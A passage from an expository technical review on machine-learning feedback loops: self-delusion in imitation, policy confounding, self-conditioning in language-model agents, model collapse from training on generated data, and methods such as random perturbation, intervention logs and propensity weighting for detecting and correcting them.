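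Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. After the agent acts, an expert who knows the hidden factor reveals what they would have done in its place. Training penalises the agent for predicting the expert's choice badly, whatever action it took. Because its own actions carry no information about the hidden factor, the agent learns not to use them as clues. The method needs an expert available during training, because once the agent departs from what the expert did in a recorded demonstration, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

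Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested further training on the model's own attempts and their real results, a remedy that needs no expert. Their agent had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches. Training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between the predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

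The share of locks the model opened rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. Its own attempts could correct its false confidence but could not give it the code, which was different in every game. The expert records were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened just 0.05 percent of the locks.

Douglas and colleagues also describe an error about the agent's *future* actions. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Engineers train a model on games played by random players and have the agent imitate the winners. Of 24 typical games, 12 start with a diamond and 3 of those win, while 12 start with a heart and 6 of those win. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the agent starts with one a third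 of the time. Yet it would always win after a first diamond, because it would imitate the winners who started that way, and they all kept choosing diamonds.

Retraining on the agent's own winning games removes this excess caution. The agent starts with a diamond in 1/3 of games at first, then in 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because the new data reflect how well the agent itself plays after a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of an agent moving first against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83.

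### Habits that fail off the usual path

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so its training data come from its own behaviour. That behaviour can create misleading patterns in the data, even though there is no expert to misread. Once the agent settles on a policy, features that do not determine the reward can begin to predict it, and the agent may learn to rely on them. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

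Let Φ be the features the agent uses and R its average reward after action a. The policy confounds Φ if

R(Φ, a) ≠ R(do(Φ), a)

or if the same mismatch affects predictions of what comes next. The left side covers only situations that the policy leads to. The right side covers every situation with those features, including ones the agent no longer visits.

In the Frozen T-Maze environment, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. A trained agent always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward, because its location reveals the colour.

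Suau and colleagues then tested the agents on a maze with ice in the middle, which made them slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's games, could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training and fell once they had settled on fixed paths, but the problem did not show up in their scores on the ordinary maze.

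DQN, a method that also learns from stored games played under earlier policies, handled the ice when its store held 100,000 experiences but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. Old games help here for the same reason that the clinic needed its log from year 0. The smaller store was enough if the agent kept choosing a random action one time in ten. For PPO, replacing 20 percent of actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not always enough in another environment, Key2Door.

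Key2Door is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key, fetches it and walks to the door, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches the last cell. An agent that relies on location alone will walk into the door and earn nothing if someone places it in the last cell without the key.

In a follow-up using this example, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that a common training formula makes such habits less likely. An action's *value* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Its *advantage* is that value minus the average value of the situations that look the same to the agent. In the last cell, moving right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages depend on how settled the policy is:

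| Chance that the agent picks the best action | Arrivals at the last cell with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses raw values, every visit with the key pushes the agent towards moving right in that cell, and the rare visits without it have no effect because their value is 0. If training uses advantages, common visits have almost no effect and the rare ones push strongly the other way. Suau derives the general rule

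advantage = (1 − p) × (value − average value of the alternatives)

where p is the share of this combination of situation and action among all those that look the same to the agent.

In all three of Suau's test environments, agents trained on advantages performed well off their usual path, and agents trained on raw values did poorly. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau suspects the cause is a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When he included that step, agents again did poorly off their usual path. He used the same simple environments as the earlier paper and draws no conclusion about complex tasks.

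### How these errors differ from copying a spurious cue

Policy confounding resembles a known problem in imitation learning. Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light is on whenever the driver brakes. The car may learn to brake in response to the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. The driver created this misleading pattern before the car had done anything, whereas the agent in the maze linked location to colour through its own choice of paths, and the link grew stronger as its policy settled.

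In self-delusion, the pattern in the expert's recordings is genuine, because the expert's pick reveals where the prize is. That pick misleads only when the model makes it in the expert's place. The remedies therefore have different purposes, even where they look alike. DAgger, an established method of imitation learning, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. It helps learners that stray into unfamiliar situations, and Ortega and colleagues point out that its benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion remains even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly.

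### Language models that continue their own mistakes

People who write text know things that the text does not contain, so a language model trained on it can misjudge many hidden factors. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to say who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on the guess in later sentences.

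The same reasoning implies that errors can lead to more errors. Suppose half of all writers are careful and make mistakes in 1 percent of lines, while the other half are careless and make mistakes in 20 percent. A model that imitates a random writer gets 10.5 percent of first lines wrong. After a mistake, the text appears 95 percent likely to be by a careless writer, and the model's chance of a mistake in the next line rises to 19 percent. Treating the first line as an intervention would have kept that chance at 10.5 percent.

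Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50 percent chance of having answered every turn correctly. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on.

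Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total, replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but even their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*.

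This fits the 2021 argument. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards an error-prone personality, which is close to inferring a careless writer. But a model might continue any pattern it sees without inferring a writer. It would help to know whether a model's own errors influence it more than other people's do. *Pigeonholing* (2026) exposed models both to wrong answers in their own earlier turns and to user errors, and reports that even initially confident models could go wrong. If user errors also mislead models, part of the effect does not depend on who made the mistake.

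Confidence protected some models more than others. *Pigeonholing* compared accuracy on spatial-reasoning problems with and without earlier wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 after two errors of its own and 0.22 after a user error, so its initial accuracy on a problem only weakly predicted its later accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.74. These correlations do not measure how far accuracy fell.

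A language model may also repeat an action merely because it tends to copy text from its input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents built on small language models that call a software tool, see the call fail and make the same call again. The failed call leaves both its own text and an error message in the model's input. To separate their effects, the paper compares the error message with a neutral one that acknowledges the call without revealing whether it succeeded. The slot machine example also combines an action with its result, and there the pull of the lever had more influence than the missing payout. Deleting the failed call may not help, because this restores the input that led to it, and a model that makes no random choices will produce the same call again.

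Outside such controlled tests, the evidence is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that about 20 percent of those on GAIA, 48 percent on ALFWorld and 33 percent on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

### Training on the agent's own attempts

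Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened these models' tendency to continue a pattern, because it rewards success. But their input also omitted the reasoning from earlier turns, and they worked out each turn without referring to previous answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Removing old turns from the input also helped a model that did not reason first, which suggests training is not the only remedy. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results.

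Removing old turns is safe when the latest total contains everything the agent needs. In other tasks, an agent that loses its history may forget what it has tried. *DeLoop* (2026) measured how often agents repeated an action and got the same result. On the CodeGym benchmark, summarising the history raised this rate from 29.0 to 57.3 percent for an agent using the model Qwen3-8B. Training the agent on examples from its own loops cut the rate to 6.1 percent. The agent then needed about a third as many steps per task and succeeded as often as before.

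More general training has had a smaller effect. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a model and its reinforcement-trained version the same 191 histories, each containing a faulty tool call. The trained version corrected the fault in its next action 41.4 percent of the time, and the original did so 27.2 percent of the time. Because the histories were identical, the difference reflects better recovery rather than fewer earlier errors. About half the histories came from each model, and the comparison does not show whether a model finds its own errors harder to correct than another model's.

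*PivotOPD* (2026) studies *on-policy distillation*, in which a stronger model advises a student in situations the student reaches. This is close to counterfactual teaching, except that the teacher need not know anything hidden from the student. Across three Qwen3 models, more than half of the failed attempts contained a mistake, usually an early one, that took the agent further from its goal. Ordinary distillation removed most failures in which the agent did not finish, but failures at these pivotal mistakes persisted. A few turns of guidance after such a mistake could often rescue the attempt, so *PivotOPD* also trains the student to recover.

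An agent can do damage without self-delusion, which is the error of treating its own actions as evidence of what an expert would have done. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the file is gone whether or not the agent makes this error. An agent that learns to restore the file has learned to repair the damage, but it may still misread its own actions.

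## Generative models trained on their own output

People publish much of what language models write, and developers train new models on web pages, so a model's text can end up in its successors' training data. In this loop, the model supplies probabilities for the next word, and the policy turns them into published text. The policy includes both the rule for picking words and the people who decide what to post. The data are the resulting web pages. The published text is both the action and the next training example, unlike in the clinic, where doctors acted on a score and a separate outcome followed. The text is seldom labeled as written by a model.

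### How copies of copies lose variety

The simplest generative model is a normal distribution, or bell curve, defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a program draws 100 values from the curve, fits a new curve to them, discards them and repeats the process with the new curve. It fits by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the 100 values most probable. This method measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. On average, the fitted variance is therefore 99/100 of the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original. A few runs that keep much more of the variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 percent.

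Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks toward zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this corrected method and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

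*Model collapse* is a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next, which then learns a distorted version of reality. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the models' distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance.

Rare cases disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. A phrase that makes up 1 percent of a text collection has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 random draws. If it is absent, a model that is trained on those draws and only copies their frequencies will never produce it. If this cycle of sampling and training repeats long enough, only one phrase will remain.

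Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate groups. The training procedure may also find a poor fit. Larger samples don't remove these last two errors.

### The experiment that started the dispute

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34.

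Perplexity rose when later generations were trained on none of the original articles, although the models still learned part of the task. When every generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original data, the damage was minor. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalising repetition doubled perplexity compared with the original runs.

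A larger share of the later models' output was text that the first model was likely to produce, which fits the loss of rare cases. But the later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Shrinking variety can't explain those passages, which the researchers attribute to errors that accumulate over the generations.

### Replacing data or keeping it

In the runs without original data, each generation's text replaced everything before it. The theorems assume the same. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) made this clear by fixing a formula that had misstated the condition. On the web, however, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear.

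Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether it matters if a model's output replaces the earlier training data or is added to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were machine-made. Each model then generated a new set of the same size. When the new set replaced the old one, errors on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the researchers added it to all the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell.

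The accumulating models had more training data, so the researchers also trained models on purely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the original stories did not come only from having more data. Models that generate molecular shapes gave similar results. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

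The same team worked out the mathematics for linear regression. If a model has d inputs, each batch contains T cases and the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected error is

c = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Later errors are multiples of c. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a pool that contains only real data.

| What the nth model trains on | Error, as a multiple of c | After 100 rounds |
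|---|---|---|
| The latest synthetic batch | n | 100 |
| Synthetic data from the latest model, n times as much | About 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | About 5.2 |
| The original batch and all synthetic batches | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | About 1.6 |
| n batches of real data | About 1/n | About 0.01 |

Each new batch consists of the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise. The predictions agree with the model already fitted to the pool, so only the noise can change the fit. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its noise changes the fit by 1/n as much as it would alone and adds 1/n² to the squared error, which is where the squares in the third row come from. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

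Accumulation therefore keeps the error bounded, but the synthetic batches add no new information. With 100 real batches, the error would be about 160 times lower.

### Why researchers disagree about the same results

Whether the third row counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In another team's experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because it counted any lasting rise in error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because they counted only errors that grow without limit.

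Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examine the theorem that the distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. The distance grows this way because the fitted mean wanders further and further from the true one. Readers may attribute the growth to vanishing tails, but the shrinking variance contributes only a limited amount. They also note that in a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, error rose and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

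*Position* concludes that catastrophic failure is unlikely as long as real data remain in the pool, but that some loss of rare material is likely. It quotes a stricter view from Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who argue that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two views are partly compatible, since a bounded error can still be much larger than the error from real data alone.

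Later theory has strengthened the case for keeping earlier data. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, study models fitted to all earlier data, real and synthetic alike, and find that even this naive procedure can avoid collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, with probability 1, the error grows without limit if new data replace the old, and collapse is avoided if data accumulate. The earlier regression results concerned only averages over many runs.

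Selection can undo this protection. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a bell curve in several dimensions and keeps only the samples nearest to a chosen target. Diversity collapses even when data accumulate, falling quickly at first and then very slowly. This result is relevant to the web because people also select what they publish. But people who know the subject can add information by rejecting false statements, whereas the simulated filter only pulls samples towards one point.

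Schaeffer and colleagues show that, for a model that copies frequencies, the number of rounds until only one item survives is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can disappear much sooner. If a phrase occurs once in the dataset and the next dataset is a sample of equal size drawn from it at random with replacement, the phrase has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in one round, however large the dataset is.

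### Inherited errors and new noise

The work on accumulation asks how much new error each round adds. Hardt instead asks how quickly a model recovers from an error it started with. He assumes unlimited data, so every model matches its training data exactly. If a share λ of those data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, then

next error = λ × current error

Training a generative model on its own output follows the retraining recursion, with λ, the synthetic share of the training data, as the feedback coefficient and human text as the stable signal. If 90 percent of the data is synthetic, an initial error shrinks to 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, of its original size after 20 rounds.

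The error still goes to zero if the share of fresh data falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever.

Recovery is much slower if developers keep all data from earlier rounds. When 10 percent of each round's additions are fresh, the error shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. If the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, about 77 percent of the error remains after 20 rounds. Halving the original error takes about 1,500 rounds, and reducing it to 12 percent takes about two billion.

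Keeping a large archive of old data dilutes new sampling noise, which is why the regression error stayed below 1.64c. But it also dilutes new evidence that could correct an old mistake.

With no fresh data, λ is 1 and Hardt's model never changes, whereas the bell curve above collapses. The difference comes from sample size. The curve loses 1 percent of its expected variance per round because each sample has 100 values. It would lose 0.0001 percent with a million values and none with unlimited data.

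Suppose each round's 100 values include 10 fresh ones from the original curve and 90 from the latest model. The expected variance then settles at about 95 percent of the original instead of falling to zero, because the fresh values keep restoring the variety that sampling removes.

### What an unlabelled archive preserves

Developers can keep all the human-written text in an archive and still lose track of how often it mentioned something, if they can't tell it from model output. Suppose 1,000 people each write an article about a medicine, and 20 percent of the articles mention a rare side effect. A flawed model mentions it in only 10 percent of its articles, and people publish 1,000 of them. The side effect now appears in 15 percent of the combined archive. A second model that matches the archive perfectly will mention it 15 percent of the time, so adding its articles leaves the figure at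 15 percent. The original 1,000 articles are still in the archive, but a developer who can't identify them can't recover the 20 percent.

The policing urn likewise kept every ball, which did not correct shares that early luck had skewed.

A record of which articles came from a model would serve as the archive's intervention record. Collection dates can partly replace it, because pages collected before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 are almost all human-written. Shumailov and colleagues therefore see a first-mover advantage for developers who gathered their data early. But an old archive has no information about a medicine approved last year, just as the clinic's log from year 0 had none about how untreated patients would fare a decade later.

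### Outputs that match the training data

In the medicine example, the first model's bias caused the harm, and the second model reproduced that bias without adding to it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) generalizes this difference into a condition for stability.

In one hypothetical example, a dataset contains photographs of female healthcare workers, and nothing in them shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the human labels say "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label therefore labels every new photograph "nurse". If people add as many of these machine-labelled photographs as there were originals, the nurse share rises to 83 percent. If the model instead picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned, the share stays at two thirds.

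Random picking is right for only 56 percent of these photographs, while always answering "nurse" is right for 67 percent. Random picking also preserves any bias in the human labels.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if a model's average bias differs from that of its training data by at most a small amount δ, whatever labels those data contain. Suppose people add m human-labelled and k machine-labelled examples per round, and the bias of the growing pool, relative to human labels, settles at B. In the worst case the model's bias is B + δ. New examples must then have the same average bias as the pool:

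B = k/(m + k) × (B + δ)

The solution is B = kδ/m, so the model's bias is

B + δ = (m + k)/m × δ

Bias can grow to at most five times δ if models label 80 percent of new examples, and to at most twice δ if they label half.

Three experiments tested the bound. In the first, half of the pictures given to an image classifier showed dogs. When 80 percent of the labels were machine-generated, the share of pictures it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over many rounds of retraining. Although this bias increased, accuracy also improved by 1.6 points because the dataset was growing.

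The second used photographs of activities in which 70 percent of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90 percent of the time, so δ was large and the bound gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the figure had risen to 97 percent when 80 percent of the labels were machine-generated, and to 95 percent when half were. For activities whose photographs mostly showed men, predictions shifted towards men.

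The third compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2. *Beam search* looks for a highly probable continuation, while *nucleus sampling* draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. The researchers counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. Human continuations averaged 0.1 quotation marks. The count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the bound. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for beam search, because picking probable text can violate faithfulness.

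The OPT-125m experiment used beam search, which probably caused some of its decline and would have done so even with unlimited samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled words at random and still saw errors rise when generated data replaced the earlier data, though the rise was faster at a setting that favoured likelier words.

Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised beam search by overfitting the model until it nearly reproduced its training data. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent, and the rate at which the model repeated memorised material rose from 11 to 25 percent.

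### How much of the web is machine-written

The size of these effects depends on how much model output enters the training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount in Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web scans that supplies text for many language models. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. Because detectors of machine-written text make mistakes, they estimated false alarms from scans made before 2022 and misses from texts of known origin.

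In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It differed widely between kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
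| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |

Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of *newly published* English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The share of all pages can still rise as new pages gradually outnumber old ones. But a stable share of new articles would not by itself make the rise accelerate, so other kinds of page or edits to existing pages may have contributed. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which found signs of machine writing in about 9 percent.

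If machine-written text made up 24 percent of new data, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about 1.3 times δ, so a faithful model could cause little amplification. But the 24 percent is a share of pages, including those that a person wrote and a model only edited. Developers also don't use all pages equally. A training set that favours well-connected sites would contain less machine-written text, while one on a subject covered mainly by small commercial sites could contain much more.

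There is less evidence on what developers do about this text. Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading laboratories have already collected human-written text from before it became mixed with generated pages, but they cite no laboratory for this. They also expect better filtering to improve training data. But a quality filter may let through fluent machine-written pages, and detectors work unevenly. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 percent of the machine-written texts in languages other than English.

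## Ways to detect and correct the loop

Software that recognises machine-written pages gives developers a rough idea of how much models have influenced their data. A clinic or a video platform has no such detector and may notice only that outcomes keep changing, which could be due to its own model or to unrelated drift. To tell these causes apart, it can randomly vary its predictions or actions and measure how outcomes respond.

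### Measuring feedback with small random changes

In 2014, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, defined feedback as the difference between the prediction a model makes now and the one it would have made if nobody had ever released its earlier predictions:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁(ŷₜ) − ŷₜ₊₁(∅)

Feedback can be measured by comparing a system's predictions with those it would have made if the organisation had released nothing in the previous period. Nobody can observe the second set of predictions while the system is running, and switching it off may be impractical if other software depends on it. An alternative is to add a small random number to each prediction before releasing it. These numbers are unrelated to anything else that could affect the next predictions, so if those predictions move with them, the cause must be feedback.

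Their example is a search engine that scores each result's newsworthiness, partly from how often people click on it. The engine features high-scoring results, which brings them more clicks and raises their scores again. Suppose engineers add 0.1 to the scores of a random half of the results and subtract 0.1 from the rest. If the first half scores 0.06 higher on average the next day, the added gap of 0.2 has produced a gap of 0.06, so each unit of released score adds 0.3 to the next score. A big news event would raise both halves equally and leave the estimate unchanged. Two-step decoding, which estimates feedback from successive models, lacks this protection against drift.

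In general, the estimate is the slope of a regression of the next prediction on the noise:

slope = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

The estimate's standard error is roughly s/(σ√n), where s is the spread of the next predictions, σ the spread of the noise and n the number of cases. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the error is 0.1. Engineers can reduce it without adding more noise by first subtracting the part of each next prediction that they can forecast from the current one. If the remaining spread is 0.2, the error falls to 0.02.

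The method can also trace feedback whose strength varies with the score, by measuring the response at many score levels and joining the measurements. It can't detect feedback that shifts every prediction by the same amount, because the noise reveals only differences between cases. Retraining could cause such a shift. The 2014 analysis keeps the model fixed, but if engineers refit it between the two days, a change to one result's score can affect the weights that determine all the other scores.

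The pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, but the feedback was artificial. The researchers took about 50,000 historical records and applied half a dozen rules, such as raising an input that was already high whenever the released prediction was positive. Over five simulated periods, their method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although they had specified in advance where to expect a jump. This is good evidence that the method works on realistic data, but the amount of feedback in the live search engine remains unknown.

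### Testing before there is a model

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more drastic test, which an organisation can run before it deploys anything. The organisation assigns each case a positive or negative prediction by coin toss, lets people act on the prediction, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Ordinary records can't support this comparison, because applicants whom a loan officer calls risky will default more often than others even if the officer's opinion has no effect on them.

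For outcomes that either happen or don't, the paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If a high score led to care that cut admissions from 40 to 15 percent, the clinic would need about 25 patients per group. If the care cut them only to 39 percent, it would need about 18,400. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula puts the expected result exactly at the threshold of significance, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

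The researchers tried the test on records from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data showed an effect for men's items but none for women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000.

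A negative result is therefore weak evidence that there is no feedback, especially because the test compares only averages. It would miss a prediction that helps half the population and harms the other half equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if the effects are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the effects.

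### What an intervention record should contain

The cheapest remedy is an intervention record, which lets analysts account for past actions. A usable log needs at least these fields:

| Field | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| The case's features before the action | The action may change them, as when a doctor stops a drug |
| Every input that influenced the choice | Leaving one out can cause confounding, even if the new model doesn't use it |
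| The prediction, and the versions of the model and policy | Different versions treat the same case differently |
| The actions that were available | An item that was out of stock had no chance of being chosen |
| The action recommended and the action taken | People override recommendations |
| The propensity of the action taken | Weighting requires it |
| The reason for any override | A doctor may have seen that a patient was frail |
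| The outcome and its date, or a note that it is missing | A refused applicant has neither repaid nor defaulted |
| Relevant actions prompted by other systems | Care prompted by an admission score may also prevent falls |

The second row would have helped the shop that recommended tents to everyone after its team dropped the type of visitor as an input. Merkov and colleagues give the correction. If x₁ stands for the inputs the new model will use and x₂ for those that only the old policy used, then

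P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁)

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. The shop estimates click rates separately for regular and new visitors, then averages them in the proportions in which those visitors arrive. For tents this gives 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 percent, and for boots 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percent, so the shop correctly recommends boots to everyone. The price is that the team must keep logging an input it wanted to drop, and must fit a larger model than the one it will use. Merkov and colleagues expect engineers to find this unappealing.

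*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes recording medical interventions as often impractical, particularly in most British healthcare settings, which lack the digital infrastructure. Even when a treatment is recorded, the record doesn't show how much a model's score influenced the doctor who chose it.

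### When a complete log is not enough

Suppose the video platform fills in every field but always puts the cooking clip on top and the gardening clip below. Two explanations fit what it sees:

| Average minutes watched | Cooking on top | Cooking below | Gardening on top | Gardening below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the slot matters | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the clip matters | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The log contains only the first and last of these four situations, and both explanations predict 5 and 3 minutes for them. Another million showings would produce the same two averages. Actions the platform never takes have a propensity of zero, so the log has no information about their results. If the platform swapped the clips in one showing out of a hundred, it would soon see whether gardening on top gets 5 minutes or 3.

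A strict cut-off lets the clinic estimate the effect of care, but only for patients near the cut-off. Patients with predicted risks of 29.9 and 30.1 percent are almost alike, but the clinic gives care only to the second group, so comparing their outcomes approximates an experiment. Patients at much higher risk may respond differently.

### Weighting by propensity

When a policy does vary its actions, analysts can correct for how often it chose each one. Suppose that over 1,000 visits a site showed item A 900 times and got 90 clicks, and showed item B 100 times and got 20 clicks. Raw clicks favour A, but only because the site showed it more often. If every visitor had a 90 percent chance of seeing A and a 10 percent chance of seeing B, dividing the clicks by these propensities gives

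A: 90 / 0.9 = 100  B: 20 / 0.1 = 200

These estimate how many clicks the site would have got by showing the same item on all 1,000 visits. In this example, they just reproduce the click rates of 10 and 20 percent.

Weighting becomes useful when the propensities differ between visitors. Suppose the same totals came from 200 regulars, who had a 40 percent chance of seeing B, and 800 new visitors, who had a 2.5 percent chance:

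| Visitors | A: clicks / showings | B: clicks / showings | Weighted clicks for A | Weighted clicks for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 regulars | 12 / 120 | 18 / 80 | 12 / 0.6 = 20 | 18 / 0.4 = 45 |
| 800 new visitors | 78 / 780 | 2 / 20 | 78 / 0.975 = 80 | 2 / 0.025 = 80 |
| All | 90 / 900 | 20 / 100 | 100 | 125 |

B is still better, but by much less than its 20 percent click rate suggests, because the site showed it mostly to regulars, who like it more.

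This estimate depends heavily on a few clicks. Two new visitors who clicked on B account for 80 of its 125 weighted clicks, because each counts as 40 people. One more click from a new visitor would have raised B's total to 165, and one fewer would have cut it to 85, below A's. The weight grows as the propensity shrinks, so at a propensity of one in a thousand, a single click would count as a thousand.

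Merkov and colleagues mention several variants that trade this instability against systematic error. One variant, clipping, caps the weights. With a cap of 20, the two new visitors contribute 40 clicks instead of 80, and B's total is 85 even when the data match the table. The estimate varies less, but it ranks the items in the wrong order. Another variant, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a model's predictions and uses weighting only to correct their errors. If the model is good, the estimate depends less on a few large weights.

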